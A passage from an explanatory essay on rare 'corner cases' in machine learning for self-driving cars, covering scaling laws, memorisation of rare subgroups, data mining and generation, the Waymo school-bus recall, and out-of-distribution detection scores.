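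Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a rival to end-to-end driving, and the companion essay promotes its own remedy, *scenario boosting*, which concentrates training on named situations where the model fails. The evidence therefore needs checking, and one important figure does not hold up. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that according to the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. They calculate that at α = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times more data.

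The paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), reports larger exponents. Its fitted formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The constant 1.69 is a floor, the estimated unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They refitted the formula to 240 results recovered from a published chart and got a data exponent of 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted results from another text collection and got 0.353.

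The figure below 0.1 probably comes from an earlier paper. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a formula with no floor and found an exponent of 0.095 for data. The choice of formula makes an enormous difference when one extrapolates:

| Fit | Data exponent | Floor | Extra data needed to cut the loss above the floor to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
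| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | None | 34 billion times |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.28 | 1.69 | 3,700 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 1.87 | 690 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 1.82 | 540 times |

Fits with and without a floor on the loss are compatible over the range that researchers measured. With a very large model and ten billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a total loss of about 2.34, of which only 0.65 depends on the amount of data. The total therefore falls about as slowly as a pure power law with an exponent of 0.08. Other fits without a floor also give low exponents, such as the 0.095 for model size that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) quotes from a study of distributed training. But researchers can't extrapolate this slow decline to a hundredfold reduction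 in total loss, because no amount of data can bring the loss below the floor. Under Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold reduction in only the part above the floor would take about 14 million times more data, far less than 10²⁰ times.

Agreement with an exponent of 0.1 doesn't confirm the theory either, since β = 1.25 is simply a value that produces that exponent. The cause of these power laws is unsettled. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions the popular idea that they come from power laws already present in the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponents from two properties of text: how fast the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps guess the next word. Their predictions, which had no adjustable parameters, closely matched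 training runs on two text collections.

### Measurements from driving

Driving data give more direct evidence. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The network uses camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds, and they measured error as the distance between the predicted end point and where the human driver went. The reducible part of this error fell with an exponent of about 0.4, a much faster decline than with an exponent of 0.1. But the fitted floor, the error that would remain however much data was added, was 54 percent of the highest error they measured, so returns diminished quickly. They estimated that a 1 percent improvement on the 8,192-hour result would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 percent about 29,000, and 5 percent about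 273,000.

These estimates may be optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted the formula to only the smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that took 8,192. A floor is also hard to distinguish from a group of rare situations where performance improves too slowly to show up in the range measured.

As the dataset grew, accuracy improved more slowly on lane changes, which made up 3 percent of the data, than on lane keeping, which made up 92 percent. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, since turns made up only 5 percent of the data and accuracy on them improved steadily up to the largest dataset. Model size also mattered, as a larger network matched the smaller one's best accuracy with 64 percent less data on lane keeping and 78 percent less on lane changes.

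Better prediction did not always lead to better driving. In a simulator, where the network's decisions determine what it sees next, the distance it drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that carry the car into positions missing from the recordings of human drivers. They tested only two motorway scenes with little traffic. However, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found that prediction improved along a power law with more data, while driving in simulation did not keep improving.

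Waymo reported better results in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained 84 models on data from 447,000 hours of human driving, using a processed description of the road and its users instead of raw images. As training compute grew, with model size and data increasing together, the number of failures in simulation fell along a power law, again towards an apparent floor. For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and used correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need more examples to capture less common behaviour.

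The kind of data and training signal also affects how fast a model learns. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that data bring larger gains when a driving model also learns to predict how the scene will develop, because this prediction task provides far more information than the driver's action alone. This fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's view that weak labels slow learning. However, these studies all measure averages over many situations, so none tests the central prediction that the training needed for one situation grows as 1/p².

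### Memorising rare subgroups

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) considers how well any algorithm could do with a fixed dataset. It models each class as a mixture of subgroups with very unequal frequencies. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. Some subgroups appear only once in the dataset, and an algorithm often cannot infer their correct labels from the other examples.

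When a training set of n examples contains only one example from a subgroup, that subgroup may have a frequency of about 1/n or be much rarer. Learning the example's label improves predictions for the whole subgroup, which matters if the frequency is about 1/n but gains almost nothing if the subgroup is much rarer. An algorithm cannot tell the two cases apart from one example, so it can get close to the best possible accuracy only by memorising the labels in both.

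Feldman defines the memorisation of an example as the difference it makes to the model's prediction on that same example:

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained on all the data] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, trained without example i]

If a detector recognises a photograph of a man carrying a ladder 90 percent of the time when the photograph is in its training set and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the memorisation is 0.7. The main result gives the cost of failing to fit such examples:

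expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with β = 1. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15 percent for ten equally common classes. Limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, can therefore harm rare subgroups most.

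Experiments have since supported the theory. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that networks memorise outliers and wrong labels, but also examples that markedly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

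Memorisation shares a weakness with worst-case loss. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that a mislabelled image and a useful image of a rare subgroup look statistically the same during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

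Feldman's theory counts examples in the dataset, while T in the signal-to-noise argument counts training steps. This is why the two seem to disagree about whether a model needs one appearance of a rare situation or a thousand. Developers usually train on the same images many times, so a large T doesn't necessarily mean a large dataset, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat them as equivalent.

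### Subgroups hidden by a good average

A rare subgroup can go unnoticed because its members share a label with many easier examples. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. One of its tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present.

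The researchers scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall score was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients already treated with a drain and only 0.77 for untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. The overall score mostly reflected the treated patients because they made up 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set.

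The network had apparently learned to rely on the drain, so rarity was only part of the problem. In the same paper, a hip-fracture network detected 98.1 percent of all fractures but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones, which were 6 percent of the cases. Rarity alone does not explain that gap, because the network detected 95.7 percent of fractures in one location that made up 5 percent of the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues conclude that poor results come from some combination of low frequency, faint visual signs, unreliable labels and misleading cues such as the drain.

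Similar subgroups occur in simpler images. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) scored test images by how closely a network's internal activity resembled its activity on training images of the same class. The network misclassified 11.2 percent of the least typical handwritten digits, compared with 0.87 percent of digits overall. Volunteers who looked at the least typical fours noticed that many had a closed, triangular top, a form found in only 6 percent of the training set's fours. In cat photographs, the same method picked out light-coloured animals, a pattern that did not stand out when the researchers looked only at the network's mistakes.

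Finding such groups is still difficult in 2026. Hospitals usually check results by recorded attributes such as age or sex, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always correspond to the attributes available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that subtle, unrecorded differences in how a machine takes an image can reduce accuracy. Grouping images by their representation inside the network may miss these differences too, because networks learn to ignore variations that don't affect the label.

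### Inputs with no examples

None of these explanations or remedies covers the aircraft on the road, because the training set has no examples of it. Failing on it adds nothing to the average loss, however dangerous the failure is. It doesn't affect the worst-case loss either, because the maximum is taken only over examples the company has collected. In the signal-to-noise formula, the signal pT stays at zero however long training lasts, so no T is large enough. Feldman's model allows for subgroups that never appear in the data, but an algorithm can't memorise a label it has never received. An audit like the chest X-ray study can measure failures on a subgroup only if its test images include members of that subgroup.

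A detector may still respond usefully to the aircraft, for example by mistaking it for a truck, which makes the car brake. But nothing in its training makes this likely, and the network may not even represent the aircraft any differently from familiar objects. The National Academies explain that deep networks learn only the visual features their training task requires. If wings never helped to tell a bus from a truck, the network may have no internal feature that responds to them.

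## Gathering and generating training data for corner cases

Developers can deliberately gather data for corner cases they anticipate. A self-driving car company, for example, can send camera cars out on rainy nights or search its existing footage for people half hidden by vans, but it cannot plan to film an object that nobody has thought of. Developers usually work on a corner case in a loop. They find an input the model gets wrong, check whether the model also fails on similar inputs, and name the group. They then collect or generate more inputs of that kind, retrain the model, and check that it still handles everything else.

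| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure | Test results, reports from the road, unlabelled footage | An input the model handles badly | The model misses an object so completely that nothing draws attention to it |
| Check that it recurs | That input and others like it | An error rate for the group | The failure was a one-off, or the label was wrong |
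| Name it | Inputs that fail together | A description, such as "pedestrian with hidden legs" | The description misses the real cause |
| Retrieve or generate variations | The description | Labelled examples | The examples are too alike, wrongly labelled or visibly artificial |
| Retrain | Old and new examples | A new model | The new examples are too few, or the model learns only those exact images |
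| Check everything else | The new model and tests of other situations | A decision to release it or not | Performance drops in a situation nobody tested |

Teams can easily misdescribe what a model's failures have in common. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, the network missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. A team that had described those failures as "faint X-rays" would have gathered faint images instead of images of collapsed lungs without a drain.

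### Searching recorded driving for rare objects

A fleet of cars records far more than people can label, and most of it shows ordinary traffic. Jiang and colleagues built a system at Waymo that picks out the rare vehicles and sends only those to human labellers. It works on laser scans, in these steps:

1. Train a detector on the data that people have already labelled.
2. Run it on the unlabelled data. For each vehicle it finds, take the detector's internal numbers for that patch of the scene and compress them into a shorter list, x.
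3. Fit a *normalizing flow* to these lists. This is a network that turns each x into a point z by a reversible calculation. Training shapes the calculation so that the points together form a bell-shaped cloud, whose density p(z) has a simple formula.
4. Give each vehicle a rarity score, r = −log p(x), where log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|. The last term corrects for how much the calculation stretches or squeezes the space around x.
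5. Send the highest-scoring vehicle to a person, who labels its whole *track*, meaning every frame in which it appears. Continue down the ranking until the labelling budget runs out.
6. Let a more powerful program, which runs outside the car, label everything else, and retrain the detector on both sets of labels.

Earlier researchers fitted flows directly to image pixels and found that the flows sometimes gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. Such flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. A detector's internal activations carry more information about what the object is.

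Jiang and colleagues tested the system on Waymo's public dataset of 1,150 scenes, each 20 seconds long. They kept the human labels for a random tenth of the data, hid the rest, and let the system request labels for 1,268 tracks, about 3 percent of those hidden. They used vehicles longer than 7 metres as a known rare group, since about 96 percent of vehicles measure between 3 and 7 metres. They also tried a different score, which measures how much five detectors trained from different random starting points disagree about an object. Both scores worked better after the researchers removed the *hard* objects, meaning those at least 50 metres away or with at most 200 laser points.

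| Selection method | Share of large vehicles among the chosen tracks |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Density score | 30.6% |
| Density score, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

The retrained detector improved most on large vehicles. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding vehicles and penalises false alarms, it scored 43.6 for them when the labelling program did all the extra labelling and 57.1 when people labelled the 1,268 chosen tracks. This is a relative gain of 31 percent, the paper's headline figure. A detector trained on human labels for the entire dataset scored 60.2, and doubling the share of tracks labelled by people to 6 percent was enough to match it.

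Choosing tracks by the detector's actual mistakes worked poorly. Jiang and colleagues used the hidden labels to find the vehicles that the detector had missed or detected with low confidence, and trained on those. The score for large vehicles was only 34, though this isn't strictly comparable with 57.1 because the run used a weaker program to label the remaining data. The researchers explain convincingly that most of the mistakes involved distant or hidden vehicles, and that more examples of those don't help.

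The method can rank only objects the detector has found. If the detector misses a strange trailer, the trailer has no box, so it gets no score and no one labels it. Length is also a crude proxy for rarity, and the experiment doesn't show how much the detector improved on odd vehicles of normal size.

### Putting a failure into words

A density score shows that a vehicle is unusual but not why. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want an AI agent to describe each failure in words so that it can look for more of the same. Their *scenario boosting* replaces the average loss, which neglects rare inputs, with this objective:

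min over θ, max over s in S, of E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

θ is the model's parameters, S is a set of named scenarios such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of varied examples of scenario s. E is the average loss over those examples. The maximum selects the scenario with the highest average loss, and training adjusts θ to lower that average, after which another scenario is the worst.

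Averaging the loss within each scenario makes the method less sensitive to wrong labels than using the worst-case loss over single examples. If each example's loss is at most 1 and a scenario has 50 examples, one wrong label adds at most 0.02 to the scenario's average, but it could determine the worst-case loss by itself.

At Mobileye, an agent called Meteor searches an archive of millions of hours of driving for the worst scenario. For each clip, a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has written a description of about 120 words, rated the clip's visibility, rarity and complexity, and recorded the weather, time of day and type of road. The archive also stores *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar clips, frames or objects.

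The agent Meteor starts from a failure on the training set and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, it suggested that the model recognised pedestrians only when a head, torso and legs were visible in the usual arrangement. It then searched the archive with queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", picked the most informative results, and ran the model on them. If the loss on these examples is clearly above average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the examples on for training. When the archive has too few examples, as with some kinds of road debris, a generative model makes new video. The generative model can also redraw a scene at night or in snow.

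This is the most complete published description of the loop as an automatic process, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's essay includes no measurements, such as error rates before and after retraining or how often Meteor's explanations are right.

The objective also has weaknesses that better engineering might not remove. If the sensors record too little in the worst scenario, such as when a pedestrian is wholly behind a van, its loss will stay high regardless of training, and the objective will keep selecting it. If a scenario is named too broadly, its average can be good even when the model fails on a subgroup, as with the overall score in the X-ray study. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count an error as reproducible only if the agent can name the scenario, which excludes any systematic failure that is difficult to put into words.

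Mobileye lists "an airplane on the road" among the scenes that Meteor finds, so Mobileye already treats the aircraft as a corner case. The company concludes that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, but that claim is too strong. Meteor starts from failures in recorded data, so it can list the strange things that Mobileye's cars have filmed and that a language model can describe, but it cannot show how many others there are.

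### Separating rare images from useless ones

Sometimes a team has a few examples of a corner case and wants to find more in a large unlabelled collection. *Active learning* uses the model to help decide which images people should label next. The usual methods choose images the model is uncertain about, which can waste labellers' time on irrelevant images or near-identical frames from one video.

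Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues (2021), in *SIMILAR*, address both problems with one formula. It uses a function f that scores a set of images and has diminishing returns, so that adding an image to a large set raises the score no more than adding it to a smaller part of that set. A simple example is a count of the different kinds of scene a set contains. For a batch A of candidate images and a set Q of examples of what the team wants, the overlap is

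I(A; Q) = f(A) + f(Q) − f(A ∪ Q)

If A contains a night-time cyclist and a bus, and Q contains only a night-time cyclist, the overlap is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The team chooses the batch with the largest overlap. To avoid a set P of unwanted images as well, it maximises

I(A; Q | P) = f(A ∪ P) + f(Q ∪ P) − f(A ∪ Q ∪ P) − f(P)

which, in the counting example, is the number of kinds of scene that A and Q share and P lacks. In practice f depends on similarities between images. Kothawade and colleagues treat two images as similar if training on either would push the model's parameters in the same direction. Since the images have no labels yet, they use the model's own guesses to work out that direction.

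They tested the search for rare classes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after making five of its ten classes ten times rarer than the others. Each method started with 125 labelled images and 25 extra examples of the rare classes as Q, then selected 125 images at a time from about 16,500 more. They ran similar tests on handwritten digits and on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their better versions beat the existing methods by roughly 10 to 18 percent in accuracy on the rare classes and 5 to 10 percent overall, largely because those versions found more rare images.

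In another test, the collection contained 10,000 photographs from two classes that the model did not need to know and only 4,000 from the eight that it did. Each image that a labeller marked as irrelevant was added to P, and the search then moved away from similar images. Accuracy on the eight classes was 5 to 10 percent higher than with existing methods.

Kothawade and colleagues call the unwanted images out-of-distribution and treat labelling them as wasted effort. In driving data this could be a serious mistake. If a labeller marks an aircraft as irrelevant because it belongs to none of the detector's classes, the search learns to avoid other aircraft. Pictures taken with the lens cap on belong in P, but pictures of strange objects on the road should be set aside for someone to review. The method also depends on the model already representing images well enough to judge their similarity,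 which it may not do for a rare class.

### Adding examples and checking the result

Once a team has found a rare group, the easiest remedy is *oversampling*, which repeats the group's examples in the training set so that they count for more in the average loss. Paterson and colleagues added 1,000 repeats of handwritten fours with a closed, triangular top, which their volunteers had identified as rare. Closed tops appeared in eight of the 25 test fours ranked least typical using the original network, but in only four of the 25 ranked least typical using the retrained network.

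Sevens with a crossbar needed more repeats. They originally made up 13 percent of the sevens, and adding 1,000 repeats had no visible effect on how typical they were for the network. A change appeared only after 4,000 repeats, when almost half the sevens in the training set had a crossbar. Paterson and colleagues don't report whether the network classified either digit more accurately afterwards. Repeats also add no variety, so a network can memorise them without learning to recognise new examples.

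For light-coloured cats, the researchers collected new pictures instead. They searched the internet for "white cat", removed the irrelevant results from the first 1,000, and added the remaining 705 to a training set of cats and dogs. The retrained network made fewer mistakes on 4,989 test images:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cats misclassified | 224 | 222 |
| Dogs misclassified | 302 | 262 |
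| Total | 526 | 484 |

Total errors fell by 8 percent, but nearly all of the improvement was on dogs. Among the cats that were least typical according to the first network, the second network corrected nine of the first's 19 errors but got two others wrong that the first had got right. Since total errors on cats fell by only two, the second network must have made at least five more errors on the other cats. Paterson and colleagues say that a gain on dogs is unsurprising when a network chooses between two classes. But they compare only one network from before with one from after, and even two networks trained on identical data will differ by some number of errors. A team that looked only at the total would conclude that the white cats had helped, and would not notice that the network had become slightly worse on ordinary cats.

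### Generated images

Some corner cases are too rare or too dangerous to film. The easiest substitute is to alter existing pictures. The CD-FKD training method described earlier alters daytime images, and it nearly doubled a detector's score on real rainy nights without using any pictures of rain in training. Part of that gain may come from other features of the method.

A simulator gives developers more control. It contains three-dimensional models of streets, vehicles and people, and calculates the images a car's camera would record. It can place a man behind a van in heavy rain a thousand times, varying his height, his coat and the street lamps. Because the program sets his position, it can also output an exact box around him, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

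Simulated images don't look quite like real photographs. Detectors often do badly even on real photographs from a different collection than their training data, as in the cross-dataset tests described earlier, and a simulator's images also have their own look. If every rainy night in the training set comes from one simulator, the detector may learn how that simulator draws rain. Mixing in real images helps guard against this, but the only reliable check is to train the detector with and without the simulated images and compare the results on real rainy nights.

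*World models* can make more lifelike scenes. These neural networks learn from recorded video to predict how a scene will continue, and many can follow a written description or a planned path for the car. NVIDIA's Cosmos models, released in 2025, and the Waymo World Model, announced in 2026, can produce driving scenes that a fleet would rarely or never record.

A generated clip can look realistic and still have the wrong label. If a developer asks for a road worker holding a stop sign, the model might instead show a person standing beside a sign fixed in the ground. The correct driving behaviour is different in that scene, so the original request would be the wrong label. A person or another program therefore has to check each clip. A simulator avoids this problem because it records every object it draws.

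Koopman expects generative AI to help with some new combinations of familiar things but doubts that it will be enough, because of its "statistical nature". That doubt is reasonable, because a world model also learns from recordings and so has little data on whatever they seldom show. It can combine a familiar van with familiar rain more reliably than it can predict how a crowd would behave around an aircraft. Mobileye's generated clips of debris and snow look impressive, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't report a comparison on real inputs to show how much the clips improve a driving system.

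### The school buses in Austin

A stopped school bus is one of the easiest traffic situations to describe in advance. Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for one on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026), though the rules for wider roads vary. People break these laws an estimated 42 million times a year.

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

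Many of the known incidents come from Austin, Texas, where the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the district documented 19 violations, including one in which a robotaxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that move a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo says this behaviour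 appeared only with that release. The change to prediction had disrupted the features for making way, and Waymo discovered the problem from cars on public roads.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The correction stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus, and it came with other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and it refused the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. On 10 December it filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

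At least five of the Austin violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software, as TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe* reports, and the district reported another on 1 December. On 19 December a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

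The district also tried to help with the training by arranging a session for Waymo to collect data on the district's buses. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article on this effort, whose headline ends "It Didn't Work". On 25 March a Waymo car passed another Austin bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

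The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has published preliminary findings on one violation. They are the most detailed public account of what went wrong after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes an incident on 12 January, a clear, dry morning. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped.

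On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency says that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the correction was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total confidential. NHTSA has not yet found that the correction failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

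The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, while the period afterwards may have lasted nearly a year. The longer period could contain more incidents even if the cars passed stopped school buses less often per mile. To tell whether the update helped, one would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

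### Why the correction may have fallen short

Koopman uses the Austin case to argue that training on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. He suspects end-to-end learning is the cause, though he says this is speculation. End-to-end learning lets a single network learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering. But if the network learns an unwanted behaviour, developers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it, since there is no separate component for school buses that they could inspect and correct.

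The public record supports the first part of his argument better than the second. Violations continued after both the update and the recall, and the data session evidently didn't end them. But Waymo describes the original fault as a conflict between two functions, predicting what others will do and avoiding them, and the remedy changed which took priority. This sounds more like a system with distinct parts than a single network, although the recall report doesn't explain how Waymo built those parts or how much of each it trained from data. The report also doesn't list a shortage of school bus examples as a cause, so it gives little reason to expect that more of them would have fixed this fault.

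The violation of 12 January fits his explanation even less well. The car stopped and requested remote help, and it drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. More training might have let the car recognize the flashing lights with enough confidence that it didn't need help, which is reasonable to expect in clear daylight. But the immediate failure was in the remote assistance, the fallback for such cases. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

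The examples may also have been unsuitable. An arranged session can provide many views of flashing lights and stop arms, but probably not the traffic around a real stop, where other drivers may be passing the bus. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a driving model can learn to stop or go based on what the cars around it do, which would be a bad guide on a street like the one in Austin. Recordings of ordinary traffic show real stops, but a model that imitates human drivers could learn from them to pass the bus.

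Waymo could settle much of this by running the software from before and after each change on the same bus encounters from its own records, none of them used in training, and publishing how often each version would have driven on. If the added data made little difference, Koopman would be right that retraining failed. Showing that end-to-end learning was to blame would require also comparing it with a system built from separate components and trained on the same bus data.

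## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

To deal with inputs that they could not plan for, engineers can add an OOD detector, a program that gives every input x a score S(x) for how unlike the training data it is. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold λ:

alarm if S(x) ≥ λ, no alarm if S(x) < λ

A low threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also sets off more alarms on ordinary ones.

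### Measuring a detector

AUROC is one of the two measures researchers mostly report. It is the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray study, and here it is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 percent. Unlike AUROC, it depends on which class counts as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats ordinary inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs missed when the detector accepts 95 percent of ordinary ones.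 An FPR95 of 60 percent therefore means that the detector wrongly flags 60 percent of ordinary inputs under the 2023 definition, but misses 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs under the 2022 definition.

### Four common scores

The simplest score uses the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw number fₖ(x) for each class k and converts these numbers into probabilities pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)). The score is high when even the most likely class has a low probability:

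S(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

The *energy* score uses the raw numbers directly:

S(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs 9, 4 and 3 for one image and 5, 0 and −1 for another. The differences between the outputs are the same, so its confidence is 99.1 percent both times. The energy scores are −9.0 and −5.0, so the second image counts as less familiar. The outputs for the second image are all lower, which can happen when an image contains little that the network responds to.

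The other two scores use the network's features, the list of internal numbers z(x) that it computes just before its answer. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example, z₍ₖ₎:

S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

A density score instead fits a simple distribution to the training features and measures how far out in it the new input lies. The best-known version, the Mahalanobis distance, fits one bell-shaped cloud per class c, with centre μ_c and a shared covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread in each direction:

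S(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Dividing by the spread makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training data vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but 400 where it is 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods, including these four. The table gives some of their AUROCs, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. "Near" test sets are harder than "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, near sets show objects similar to the training classes, while far sets show things like digits and textures.

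| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

No method was best on every benchmark. The nearest-neighbour score is the best of these four on CIFAR-10 but only third on the near ImageNet sets, where the Mahalanobis distance is little better than guessing. A team therefore can't expect benchmark rankings to hold on its own data.

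### Finding unknown objects pixel by pixel

A small object on the road may hardly change a score for the whole image. Researchers therefore also work on *anomaly segmentation*, which scores every location in the image so that the car knows where the unfamiliar thing is. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, describe a recent method:

1. Two large networks, which other researchers trained on varied images without labels, turn each small patch of the image into features z.
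2. Normalizing flows, the reversible calculations that Jiang and colleagues used to rank vehicles by rarity, learn the density p(z | y) of these features for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes y.
3. The method adds up the densities, weighted by how common each class is: p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) P(y). A patch with a low total gets a high anomaly score.
4. A separate program, SAM3, outlines the objects in the image, and the method averages the score within each outline.
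5. SAM3 then looks for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the method sets the score there to the lowest value in the image.

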